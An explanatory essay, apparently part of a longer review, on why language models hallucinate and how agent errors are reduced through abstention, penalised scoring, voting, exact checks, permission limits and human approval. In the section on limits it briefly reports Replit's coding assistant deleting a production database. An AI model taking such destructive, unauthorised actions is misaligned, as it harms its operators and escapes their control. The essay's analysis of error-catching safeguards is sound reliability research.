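The proof's formula also gives a very large number of training examples. With an alphabet of 26 letters and inputs of up to ten letters, it starts from $26^{11}$, or about 3.7 quadrillion, and multiplies it by further factors. If 0.5% of inputs are longer than ten letters and the developer wants an error rate below 1% with 99% confidence, the formula gives about $3 \times 10^{19}$ examples. Even a short request such as "refund my order" is longer than ten letters.

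A cleverer program would face the same limit under the same assumptions. Suzuki and colleagues prove that if the number of training examples is at most half the number of possible inputs, then for any learner there is a set of right answers on which it errs at least half the time on average. The proof allows any set of right answers, so knowing the answer to one message need not help predict the answer to the next. The diagonal argument allows this too, so both results concern a case in which no learner can generalise.

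Suzuki and colleagues take the huge numbers as a sign that a useful theory has to make assumptions about language, not as an estimate of what real models need. This seems right, because an agent can learn from a few thousand examples to look up an order before refunding it and then do so for messages it has never seen, which the memoriser cannot do. However, the theorem does not cover that kind of learning. It shows that some data set would be enough for a memoriser, and Suzuki and colleagues state explicitly that this holds whether or not anyone could realistically prepare the data.

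The theorem does show that the diagonal argument doesn't explain the errors people actually see. If a support-desk agent keeps paying the wrong customers, Suzuki and colleagues would attribute the errors to the data or the algorithm, including limits on its computing time. They leave open whether any affordable data set would fix the problem. They consider only models without randomness, so their result gives no error rate for an agent that samples its outputs.

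As they say, whether a tiny probability of error is negligible is no longer a mathematical question. They appeal to information theory, where engineers accept ignoring a vast number of very unlikely messages in order to compress data. The comparison works for a desk that handles thousands of small refunds. It is less reassuring when rare requests are also expensive, because a wrong refund of $10 and a wrong refund of $100,000 each count as one error in the hallucination probability.

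Unlike most language models, the memoriser leaves the answer blank when given an unfamiliar input. In the proof, a blank is an error unless the task allows one. If blanks were always allowed, the memoriser would never make a mistake, even after a single training example, but at that stage it would also be almost useless.

### Why models guess at facts they have rarely seen

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three OpenAI researchers and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, traces false answers to pretraining. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

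Their argument compares producing true statements with the seemingly easier job of recognising them. Divide all plausible statements into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. The model's error rate, $\text{err}$, is the probability that a statement it generates belongs to $E$. Now give the model a recognition test in which half of the items are valid statements, as common as they are in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. The model passes a statement as valid if it would generate it with a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of items it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

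$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

For example, if 1,000 people's birthdays are mentioned equally often and the training sample contains 800 of them, the model has no information about the other 200. It therefore spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for each of those people.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ | Share of test items that the model misjudges | 10%, because it rejects 200 true birthdays, a fifth of the valid half |
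| $\lvert V\rvert/\lvert E\rvert$ | Valid statements per possible error | 1,000 / 364,000, or 0.3% |
| $\delta$ | Gap between the model and real text in the total probability of the statements that the model passes as valid | 0, because both give the 800 known birthdays 80% |
| $\text{err}$ | Share of generated statements that are false | 19.9%, because it guesses a fifth of the time and is nearly always wrong |

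The bound comes to 19.7%, just under the true rate. The factor of two appears because valid statements make up only half of the test, so a model that rejects a fifth of them gets only a tenth of the test wrong. When the model generates statements freely, a fifth of them are still about people whose birthdays were not in its training data. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so nearly all of these statements are false. The proof also covers a model that classifies falsehoods as valid. Each such falsehood adds at most $1/(2|E|)$ to the model's error rate on the test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$, at least twice as much.

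The term $\delta$ measures how far a model departs from a weak form of calibration. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often things happen. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements it classifies as valid, scaling their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training makes such improvements.

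Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the share of facts that a model has never seen. If a fifth of the facts in a sample occur exactly once, the chance that the next fact will be new is also about a fifth. Kalai and Vempala used this estimate to link errors to facts seen once, and Kalai and colleagues extended the result to cover questions and the answer "I don't know". If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts correction terms, so the guaranteed minimum error rate for a perfectly calibrated model is about 19% with a billion training examples and about 8% with a million.

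This counts against the view that more text alone will remove the errors. A larger collection repeats some facts that used to appear once, but it also adds new facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections whose items follow a power law, a constant fraction of the items appears exactly once however large the collection grows.

The theory does not predict errors on every kind of fact. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because capitals appear often in their training data. Kalai and Vempala also see no statistical reason for errors on facts that follow a rule, such as arithmetic. The instruction to look up an order before refunding it is such a rule. A supplier's bank account number is an arbitrary fact, but an agent can look it up instead of remembering it.

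Models do make mistakes about things that follow rules, and Kalai and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the model rather than the data. DeepSeek-V3, which reads text as tokens rather than letters, counted two or three Ds in DEEPSEEK in ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out first and correctly counts one.

On this view, randomness itself is a minor source of error. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model whose probabilities exactly matched an error-free distribution of text would make no errors, even when sampling, because every text it could draw would be valid. A softmax with finite scores cannot give errors a probability of exactly zero, but it can make that probability arbitrarily small. But Kalai and colleagues say an exact match would need "prohibitively large training data".

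### Declining to answer

A model can avoid errors more easily by declining to answer some questions than by learning every fact. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers. It answers questions on the list, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and calculations such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Because this program never hallucinates, they conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining.

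The bound allows this because of $\delta$. Suppose the model in the birthday example learns to say "I don't know" about the 200 people it has never read about. Its error rate drops to zero, but it now gives "I don't know" a fifth of the probability that the training text gave to true birthdays. So $\delta$ rises from 0 to 20%, the right-hand side falls slightly below zero, and the bound permits an error rate of zero. A model that avoids errors in this way has to stop imitating the text it learned from, and later training is meant to bring about that change. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

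OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that a model will never answer every question correctly, because some questions have no answer that it could find, but that it can still avoid false answers by abstaining. Abstaining well may not require a large model. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can say so, while a model that knows some Māori has to judge how likely its answer is to be correct.

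In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, Vempala said there was no reason in principle why later training could not reduce hallucination to zero. This is slightly too strong for a model that samples, because the choice between answering and abstaining is also random. A model with a 99.9% chance of abstaining when it should will still answer one time in a thousand. Training can make that rarer, and always taking the most likely token would remove the randomness.

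### How scoring rewards guessing

Abstaining seems effective, but models still often guess when they are uncertain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, attribute this to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A random guess at a birthday then has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" always earns nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of ten widely used tests that they reviewed gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. One of the nine, SWE-bench, has models repair software and gives a failed repair the same score as an admission of doubt.

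Their remedy is to take points off for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Let $c$ be the chance that the model's answer is right and $L$ the penalty for a wrong one. The expected score for answering is $c - L(1-c)$, and abstaining scores zero, so answering pays only when

$$c > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Suppose the support agent is 60% sure that a customer means the first of two orders. Under ordinary scoring, choosing that order earns 0.6 points on average and asking earns 0. With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong choice, choosing it earns $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ on average, so the agent should still choose. With a penalty of 3, choosing it earns $0.6 - 1.2 = -0.6$, so the agent should ask.

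Penalties for wrong answers can also reverse the ranking of models. OpenAI reported that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The table shows what each would score per 100 questions under different penalties.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Always abstaining |
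|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −651 | −212 | 0 |

The older model gives nearly three times as many wrong answers and still scores higher, but only if the penalty is below about 0.04. Neither model was told about a penalty before answering, so the lower rows show worse scores than the models would get if they were told.

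In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues told four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) the penalty for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

The same experiment tested a simple way to catch guesses. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring this lowered every model's score, and Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. With a stated penalty of 1, Gemini's average score rose from 0.46 to 0.55, and the other three models improved as well. A developer who watches only accuracy would therefore reject a method that reduces errors.

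This is good evidence that ordinary scoring discourages caution. It is weaker evidence that better scoring would produce cautious models, because Kalai and colleagues changed the instructions and added a check but did not train any model under the new rules. Their theory provides a reason to expect an improvement, but no estimate of its size.

### Stopping and asking

For an agent, abstaining means stopping or asking before it acts. The penalty can then come from real costs instead of an examiner's choice. If a question to the customer costs $a$ and a wrong action costs $b$, the agent should act only when the expected cost of a mistake, $(1-c)\,b$, is smaller than $a$. That gives

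$$c > 1 - \frac{a}{b}$$

If asking a question costs $2 in time and annoyance and a wrong refund costs $80, the agent should be at least 97.5% sure before paying without asking. Before deleting a database worth a million dollars, it should be at least 99.9998% sure. At 99.99% confidence, the expected loss is $100, or fifty times the cost of asking. Probably no one could verify that an agent's confidence is accurate to that many decimal places, so in practice such an agent should always ask before deleting anything valuable.

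Asking makes an agent less useful, and how much less depends on whether the agent can tell its doubtful cases from the rest. Suppose a desk gets 10,000 requests a year, of which 9,000 are easy and 1,000 are hard, and the agent is right on 99.9% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. If it acts on every request, it makes about 409 mistakes. If it asks about only the hard ones, it makes about 9 mistakes but has to ask 1,000 questions.

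If the agent cannot tell the two kinds apart and reports 96% confidence every time, it is still calibrated, because that figure is correct on average. But at a threshold of 97.5% it would ask about all 10,000 requests, and at 90% it would ask about none and make all 409 mistakes. Kalai and Vempala give a similar example of a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

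Actions also differ from answers in that an agent cannot always abstain safely. In the theory of Kalai and colleagues, "I don't know" is always a valid reply, but an agent that takes money from one account and stops before paying it into another has still made an error. The agent has to recognize its uncertainty before the first step it cannot undo, and training that rewards caution only in the final answer would not teach it to do so.

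### Unfamiliar requests and changed conditions

Sceptics reply that the favourable results all assume a world that stays the same. Suzuki and colleagues assume that a model encounters the same distribution of data in use as in training, and Kalai and Vempala assume an unchanging world and perfect training data. Kalai and colleagues themselves list a change of distribution among the causes of error. They give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which a model may get wrong if it has seen few similar questions.

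Suppose training has brought an agent's error rate down to 0.01% on the kinds of request it learned from, and 2% of this year's requests are of a new kind. The guarantee does not cover the new requests, so the overall error rate could be as high as about 2%, roughly 200 times the tested rate. Collecting more examples of the old kind would hardly lower that limit.

A change in the rules is worse than a new kind of request, because the request still looks familiar. If the company stops refunding sale items in March, an agent trained on thousands of earlier refunds may choose the wrong action with high confidence, so a rule that tells it to ask when its confidence is low does not help. Defenders of training would answer that the agent should read the current policy instead of relying on memory, and that developers can train it on many different policies so that it learns to follow whichever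 one it is given.

However, models do not always use the information they are given. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong et al., 2026) tested models on 500 everyday choices in which a familiar habit points to the wrong action. In one, a tester is waiting at an inspection pad to check a trailer's brakes, and the model has to decide whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. One model chose to walk. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.8% for GPT-5.2, 16.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36.4% for DeepSeek V3.2. Every request included the deciding fact, so none of these errors came from missing information. The questions were designed to mislead models, so the rates do not indicate how often such errors happen in ordinary work.

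Hu and colleagues' second test is more directly relevant to abstention. Each of its 2,925 questions described a scientist and asked which of two similar candidates fitted, with one fact ruling out the wrong candidate. The researchers also asked about the relevant facts in two separate questions. In 36% to 80% of the wrong choices, depending on the model and its settings, the model had answered both separate questions correctly but did not use that knowledge when choosing.

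They then tried to detect the errors of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from signs of uncertainty such as disagreement between repeated answers. Three methods scored between 0.53 and 0.58, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many of the wrong answers were confident, so abstaining when unsure would have let most of them through. A checking program given the full profiles of both scientists scored 0.99. A model this small is weak evidence of how well leading models can detect their own errors, but the result does show that a model can be confident and wrong even when the facts are available.

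Defenders can fairly say that walking to a brake test without the trailer is a mistake about a rule, not an arbitrary fact, and that Kalai and Vempala's theory gives no statistical reason for such mistakes to persist. Better reasoning fixed errors in counting letters, and developers can add examples with trailers and brake tests to the training data. The natural reply is LeCun's long-tail argument that there will always be traps nobody has thought to add. The disagreement then depends on whether training on known traps also reduces errors on unknown ones.

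## The view that errors must be caught outside the model

Nobody can list every trap an agent will meet, so we can't be sure that training has covered them all. Many engineers therefore assume that the model will sometimes be wrong, and build the rest of the system to keep its mistakes from doing harm. Computers already contain unreliable parts, since bits in memory and on communication lines occasionally flip by accident. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that error correction lets people use computers as if these flips never happened.

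Uwe Friedrichsen (2026), a software architect, writes in *Do not turn AI into software* that language models "are never fully deterministic, reliable, or secure", and that expecting them to become as reliable as ordinary software is a mistake. Amazon Web Services' guidance *Predictable task execution* recommends giving each agent one narrow task, a fixed output format and as few permissions as possible.

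Government agencies give similar advice about dangerous equipment. Nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which covers the systems that run dams, wastewater plants and traffic controls. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for these systems, because the models can give operators false information. The agencies see a use for language models on the business side of a plant. Where AI controls equipment, they want a human involved and a fallback to conventional automation or manual control.

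*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultancy Adelard for Britain's nuclear regulator, sets out three ways to justify using an AI component that sometimes fails. The component's owner can show that the failures cause no hazard, that other parts of the system stop the hazard, or that the component prevents greater risks than it creates.

### Voting

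One way to catch an error is to run the model several times and take the most common answer. Suppose an agent proposes the right action with probability $p$ and errors on separate runs are independent. With an odd number of runs $n$, the chance that a majority is right is

$$P = \sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

If an agent is right 90% of the time, the probability that all three runs are right is 72.9%, and the probability that exactly two are right is 24.3%. The majority is therefore right 97.2% of the time. The right-hand column below shows what happens if the agent misunderstands the same 1% of tasks on every run and is right 90% of the time on the rest.

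| Runs | All errors independent | 1% of tasks always misunderstood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 96.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 98.2% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 98.9% |

Adding more runs never raises the right-hand column above 99%. If the support agent always takes "refund my order" to mean the latest order, all nine runs will choose the latest order, even when the customer meant an earlier one. Voting can also lower the success rate. An agent that proposes the right action 40% of the time, and the same wrong action otherwise, succeeds on 35% of tasks with three votes and 32% with five. So the benefit of voting depends on how much of an agent's error comes from chance.

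The program also has to compare proposals before it carries any of them out, since three runs that each issue a refund would pay the customer three times. To compare them, it needs a way to tell whether two proposals are the same, which is easy for a tool name and an order number but hard for two differently worded apologies.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and his colleagues at Cognizant's AI lab and the University of Texas at Austin used voting to make all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi without a mistake. Their model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering.

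They made every move a separate task. Each call to the model included the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and asked for one move and the resulting position. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move was of another disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move that didn't involve the smallest disk. Because each call started fresh, the model never had to process a long record of earlier moves.

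The program kept asking until one answer had three more votes than any other. To see why a lead works so well, suppose there is only one wrong answer, and let $k$ be the required lead. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by $k$, and swap right and wrong throughout. The original has $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the swapped version. The chance of choosing the right answer is therefore

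$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

At 90% accuracy, requiring a lead of three votes makes the decision right 99.86% of the time and takes 3.7 votes on average, so it is more accurate than a fixed vote of five and uses fewer votes. In the experiment, the model got roughly one move in a thousand wrong. At that rate, the formula predicts about 1,050 wrong moves over the whole puzzle if the program accepts the first answer, and about one if it requires a lead of two. With a lead of three, the chance of even one wrong move is about 0.1%. A lead of four would keep the chance about that low for a task a thousand times as long.

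The program also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and requested a new one. About one in ten answers longer than 700 tokens was wrong. Meyerson and colleagues found that discarding suspect answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The system finished the puzzle without an error. It needed at least three answers per move, or over 3.1 million in total, and nearly all the cost came from those first three rounds of answers. The researchers had projected what the whole job would cost with different models, and estimated that the model they used would save thousands of dollars over the other commercial models they considered. Asking for one move at a time was essential. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves, two answers would hardly ever match, and by the researchers' formula the job would cost about 22,000 times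 as much at an error rate of one in a thousand.

Move 10,241 took 18 votes. The program listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in the wrong answers the model read one list from the wrong end, so it treated disk 14 as the top disk on its peg and moved disk 13 onto it. The right answer eventually won, but if the model had misread that list more often than not, voting would have selected the wrong move. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that one such step can ruin a long task. They suggest rewording the question between votes, or using different models, to make the same mistake less likely to recur.

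Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) calls reliability "a systems challenge, not a model-size race" and looks forward to similar systems in hospitals, factories and government. But the puzzle is unusually well suited to the method. Each move has one right answer, the researchers supplied the strategy, and the position contains everything the model needs to know. They could also measure the error rate on sample moves before paying for the full run. In a smaller trial, the model had to divide up the work itself to multiply pairs of five-digit numbers. With enough votes it got them all right, but multiplication also has exact answers. At the support desk, someone would first have to decide what the steps are, and voting can't determine which order a customer had in mind.

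### Exact checks

Some checks don't use a model's judgement. The simplest is the format check, or schema. It can reject a refund command that has no order number or a negative amount, but not a correctly formatted one for the wrong amount.

Tests can check what the output does. If an agent rewrites the code that calculates refunds, the desk can run the new code on 200 past orders and compare the results with the correct amounts. This catches any error that affects one of those orders. If none of them used a discount code, the test will miss a mistake in handling discount codes.

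A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. A suitable proof could establish that the desk's code never refunds more than the price of an order, even for orders nobody has thought of. But somebody has to translate the refund policy into a formal statement, and the checker cannot detect errors in that translation. If the policy actually limits refunds to the price less postage, the checker would still accept the proof.

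Adelard doubts that conventional software can usually check an AI component's answers, because an owner who had software that could produce the right answer would use it instead. This argument is fair for working out what a customer means, but less convincing for tasks where an answer is easier to check than to find, such as proofs. The Hanoi puzzle falls between the two. A few lines of code that reject any position with a disk on top of a smaller one would have caught the wrong answers at move 10,241, which the format check passed. But that code would accept moving the smallest disk anticlockwise, which is legal but incorrect.

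### Limits on what the agent can do

Developers can also make some actions impossible. The support agent might have no tool for deleting records, and its refund tool might reject refunds above $100 or for orders the agent has not looked up. The model may still output a command to refund $5,000, but the command will fail. With read-only access to the production database, Replit's coding assistant could not have deleted it. AWS recommends enforcing such limits in the systems that control access, so that the limits apply whatever the model outputs. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advised organisations to give agents only the permissions that their approved tasks require.

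If the software enforcing it works, a limit reduces the probability of the actions it forbids to zero, which training cannot do. But a permitted action can still be wrong. Suppose a customer has an $80 order and a $60 order, and the $60 order arrived broken. A limit of $100 per refund would not stop an agent from refunding the $80 order by mistake. It also would not stop an agent stuck in a loop from issuing a thousand $90 refunds, unless someone also sets a limit on the daily total.

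The more freedom an agent has, the harder it is to list the limits it must stay within. Adelard thinks nobody is likely to identify all the sequences of actions open to a fully autonomous system, let alone determine which are safe. A monitor could then react only after the system had entered an unsafe state. Adelard would therefore confine such systems to work that has no bearing on safety, or to settings where physical barriers limit the damage, such as an enclosed space for a robot. Staying within limits also doesn't make an agent good at its job, since, as Adelard observes, a random number generator could stay within safe bounds too.

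### Undo and approval

Some permitted mistakes can be reversed. The desk can hold each refund for a day before the money leaves, and an engineer can restore a damaged database from a backup. This helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, and a customer who receives $80 instead of $60 may not mention it. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) add in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that an agent may repeat an error before anyone notices it. Even when the mistake is caught, restoring last night's backup loses today's orders. Other mistakes, such as sending a confidential email to the wrong person, cannot be reversed.

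The usual advice is to have a person approve irreversible actions before they are taken. According to Cybersecurity Dive, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and other national agencies, calls for approval "where the cost of error is high", such as when deleting critical records. AWS suggests sorting actions by risk and reversibility into those the agent takes alone, those it reports and those that must wait for approval. If every action has to wait, the reviewers become a bottleneck.

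A reviewer can catch a mistake that no rule describes, but only if the information they are given reveals it. A request to approve an $80 refund on a genuine order looks fine to someone who hasn't read the customer's message. Reviewers also pay less attention as they get used to a system that is nearly always right. For this reason, the *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, on a British trial programme for AI medical devices, warns that human oversight may be inadequate as a "fixed" safety control. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes a year and a reviewer catches 90% of them, so 10 get through. With a better model that makes only 10 mistakes, 1 would get through if the reviewer stayed as attentive, but 5 would if the reviewer grew bored and caught only half.

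Combining checks works best when they miss different mistakes. If each of three checks misses 10% of errors and the misses are independent, one error in a thousand gets past all three. But the $80 refund on the wrong order could get past every check described so far, because its format is valid, the amount is within the limit, the customer doesn't complain, and the reviewer sees a real order. If the agent always misreads such requests, voting won't catch the error either.

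### The case for a better model

Supporters of training can point to gaps of this kind and add that checks work much better when the model is good. The table uses the formula for voting with a lead to show how much better. It gives the lead needed for a 95% chance of finishing the million-move puzzle without an error, assuming independent votes and one wrong alternative at each move.

| Accuracy of a single answer | Lead needed | Average votes per move |
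|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | No lead is enough | – |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99.99% | 2 | 2 |

Voting works only if the model's most likely answer is already right, and that has to come from training. Some other checks depend on training too. Adelard expects some AI components to behave in such complex ways that only another AI system can monitor them, and that monitor will make mistakes of its own.

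A check also becomes less worthwhile as the model improves. Suppose a check flags 99% of wrong refunds and 1% of right ones. If the agent gets 1% of 10,000 refunds wrong, the check flags 99 wrong refunds and 99 right ones. If the agent gets only 0.01% wrong, the check flags about one wrong refund and 100 right ones. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead them to make errors of their own. If each flagged refund costs $2 to review and each mistake costs $80, the refund desk spends $396 to save about $7,900 with the weaker model, and about $200 to save $80 with the better one. With the better model, the desk would save money by dropping the check, but a company whose agent could delete a million-dollar database should still keep one.

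Adelard warns that changing a model's training data removes some errors but adds others, in ways that nobody can feasibly predict, so the owner has to test the model again after each update. An update doesn't affect the $100 limit on refunds, because that limit is enforced outside the model.

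## How much error comes from chance differences between runs

If random choice causes agents' errors, an agent that always takes its most likely action should err far less. Suppose the support desk handles three kinds of case in equal numbers, and the agent gives the right action a probability of 0.9 for lost parcels, 0.6 for damaged goods and 0.4 for partial refunds. On partial refunds, the remaining 0.6 goes to one wrong action, refunding the full price.

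| Task | Success when sampling | Success when always taking the most likely action |
|---|---|---|
| Lost parcels | 90% | 100% |
| Damaged goods | 60% | 100% |
| Partial refunds | 40% | 0% |
| Average | 63% | 67% |

Removing the randomness gains less than four percentage points. The agent now handles damaged goods correctly every time, but it gets every partial refund wrong, so its error there has become systematic.

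The result is sensitive to small changes. If the agent gave the right action on partial refunds a probability of 0.55, it would succeed 68% of the time by sampling and 100% by always taking the most likely action.

The share of error due to variance is a poor guide to what removing the randomness gains. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. On a task with success rate $p$, the failure rate splits into

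$$1-p = (1-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

where the first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Averaged over the three tasks, the squared bias is 17.7% and the variance is 19%, so variance makes up 52% of the error. But an agent with no variance at all still fails 33.3% of the time, compared with 36.7% before, because the squared bias on partial refunds rises from 0.36 to 1.

### Why runs differ at temperature zero

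Setting the temperature to zero often fails to make runs identical. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because rounding loses the 0.1. Subtracting $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

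A model's scores come from very long sums. Adding the terms in a different order can change the last digits of the scores, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores.

In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab argued that differences between runs come mainly from changes in the load on the server. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch, which varies with load, affects the order of the additions. So the support agent could choose a different action because the server was busy. Many engineers had attributed the differences to the chips, which do many calculations in parallel and may finish them in a different order each time. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's explanation that a model's computation usually contains no step in which the order of finishing matters.

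Thinking Machines Lab ran the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). The lab then replaced the relevant operations with "batch-invariant" ones, which do the arithmetic the same way for any batch size, and all the outputs matched. Morph, which sells a model for editing code, puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%.

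Repeatable output helps an engineer trace a fault, but it need not be correct. All 80 outputs could have been acceptable, and 1,000 identical outputs could all contain the same mistake. Customers also word the same request differently. Rabanser and colleagues had a model reword each of their agent tasks five ways, and several agents were much less accurate on the reworded tasks. In one of their examples, a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". A perfectly repeatable agent could still treat customers differently, cancelling for everyone who uses one phrase and for no one who uses the other.

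### What happened when researchers removed the randomness

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested whether agents do better without randomness. They used OSWorld, a collection of desktop computer tasks, and ran each task three times. They ran three open models first with the usual sampling and then at temperature zero with batch-invariant operations.

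| Model | Average success, sampling | Average success, no randomness | Success on all three runs, sampling | Success on all three runs, no randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% | 29.3% | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 25.9% | 12.5% | 18.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% | 29.0% | 15.2% | 20.5% |

Two models improved by three or four points on average, and one got worse by about as much. In the support-desk example, the effect could also be positive or negative. Most of the failures remained for all three models.

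The agents still succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others. Because the models now gave the same output for the same input, the differences must have started in the computers they were operating. For example, a window might open a moment later on one run than on another. To see how much such details matter, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the desktop that did not affect the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 61.2% of tasks on all three runs with the original desktop, but 55.7% when two of the three runs used altered desktops. GPT-5 dropped from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance, and Kimi K2.5 hardly changed.

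The researchers suggest that randomness may help an agent adapt. An agent that always takes its most likely action may keep clicking a button that does nothing, whereas an agent that samples will eventually try something else. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and it does not explain why two of the models did better without randomness.

### How the mix of errors changes

Hägele and colleagues asked whether the errors of more capable models come mainly from bias or from variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, which were leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety-related behaviour. For each task, they calculated the share of error due to variance, which they call "incoherence".

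The most consistent result was that the share of error from chance differences grew with the length of the run. This held for every model and kind of task, whether length was measured in tokens of reasoning or in actions. When a model reasoned for a long time and got the answer wrong, it tended to give different wrong answers on different runs.

It is less clear that longer reasoning causes the variation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment does not settle this, because it grouped questions by the average number of reasoning tokens the models used, and hard questions may lead to both longer reasoning and more scattered answers. Hägele and colleagues report that the pattern remains when they control for difficulty. They also compared runs on the same question and found that the share of error due to variance rose sharply when a model happened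 to reason for longer than usual.

That comparison rules out differences between questions, but a run may also become long because it is already going badly. The best evidence on this is that the variance share fell slightly when the researchers deliberately allowed the models more reasoning. Long reasoning therefore looks more like a result of a run going badly than the cause, and limiting an agent's reasoning would probably not make the agent more consistent.

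As models grew, the variance share fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on hard ones. To study size under controlled conditions, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was a bowl-shaped quadratic, and the model had to predict each next step downhill. Larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning that their aim at the right point improved sooner than the steadiness of their steps towards it.

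A larger model can make fewer errors even when variance accounts for a larger share of its total error. Hägele and colleagues state that both bias and variance fall as models grow, and that they measured the type of error separately from its rate. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 16% and a variance of 4%, and a larger one has 2% of each. The variance share rises from 20% to 50%, although the variance halves and the total error falls from 20% to 4%.

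RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected to the paper's use of the word "incoherence", calling it misleading because its technical meaning is so far from the ordinary one. RobertM noted that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that the measure is undefined for a rock until someone specifies a training objective and a way to compare the rock's results with the correct ones. This reply answers the example of the rock but not that of the model.

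The share of error due to variance can still help in choosing a remedy. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several runs reduced variance, as the theory of voting predicts, but they doubt that this is practical for agents whose actions cannot be undone. Voting on proposals before acting avoids this problem, but is awkward when each action depends on the result of the last.

### Agents that repeat a task five times

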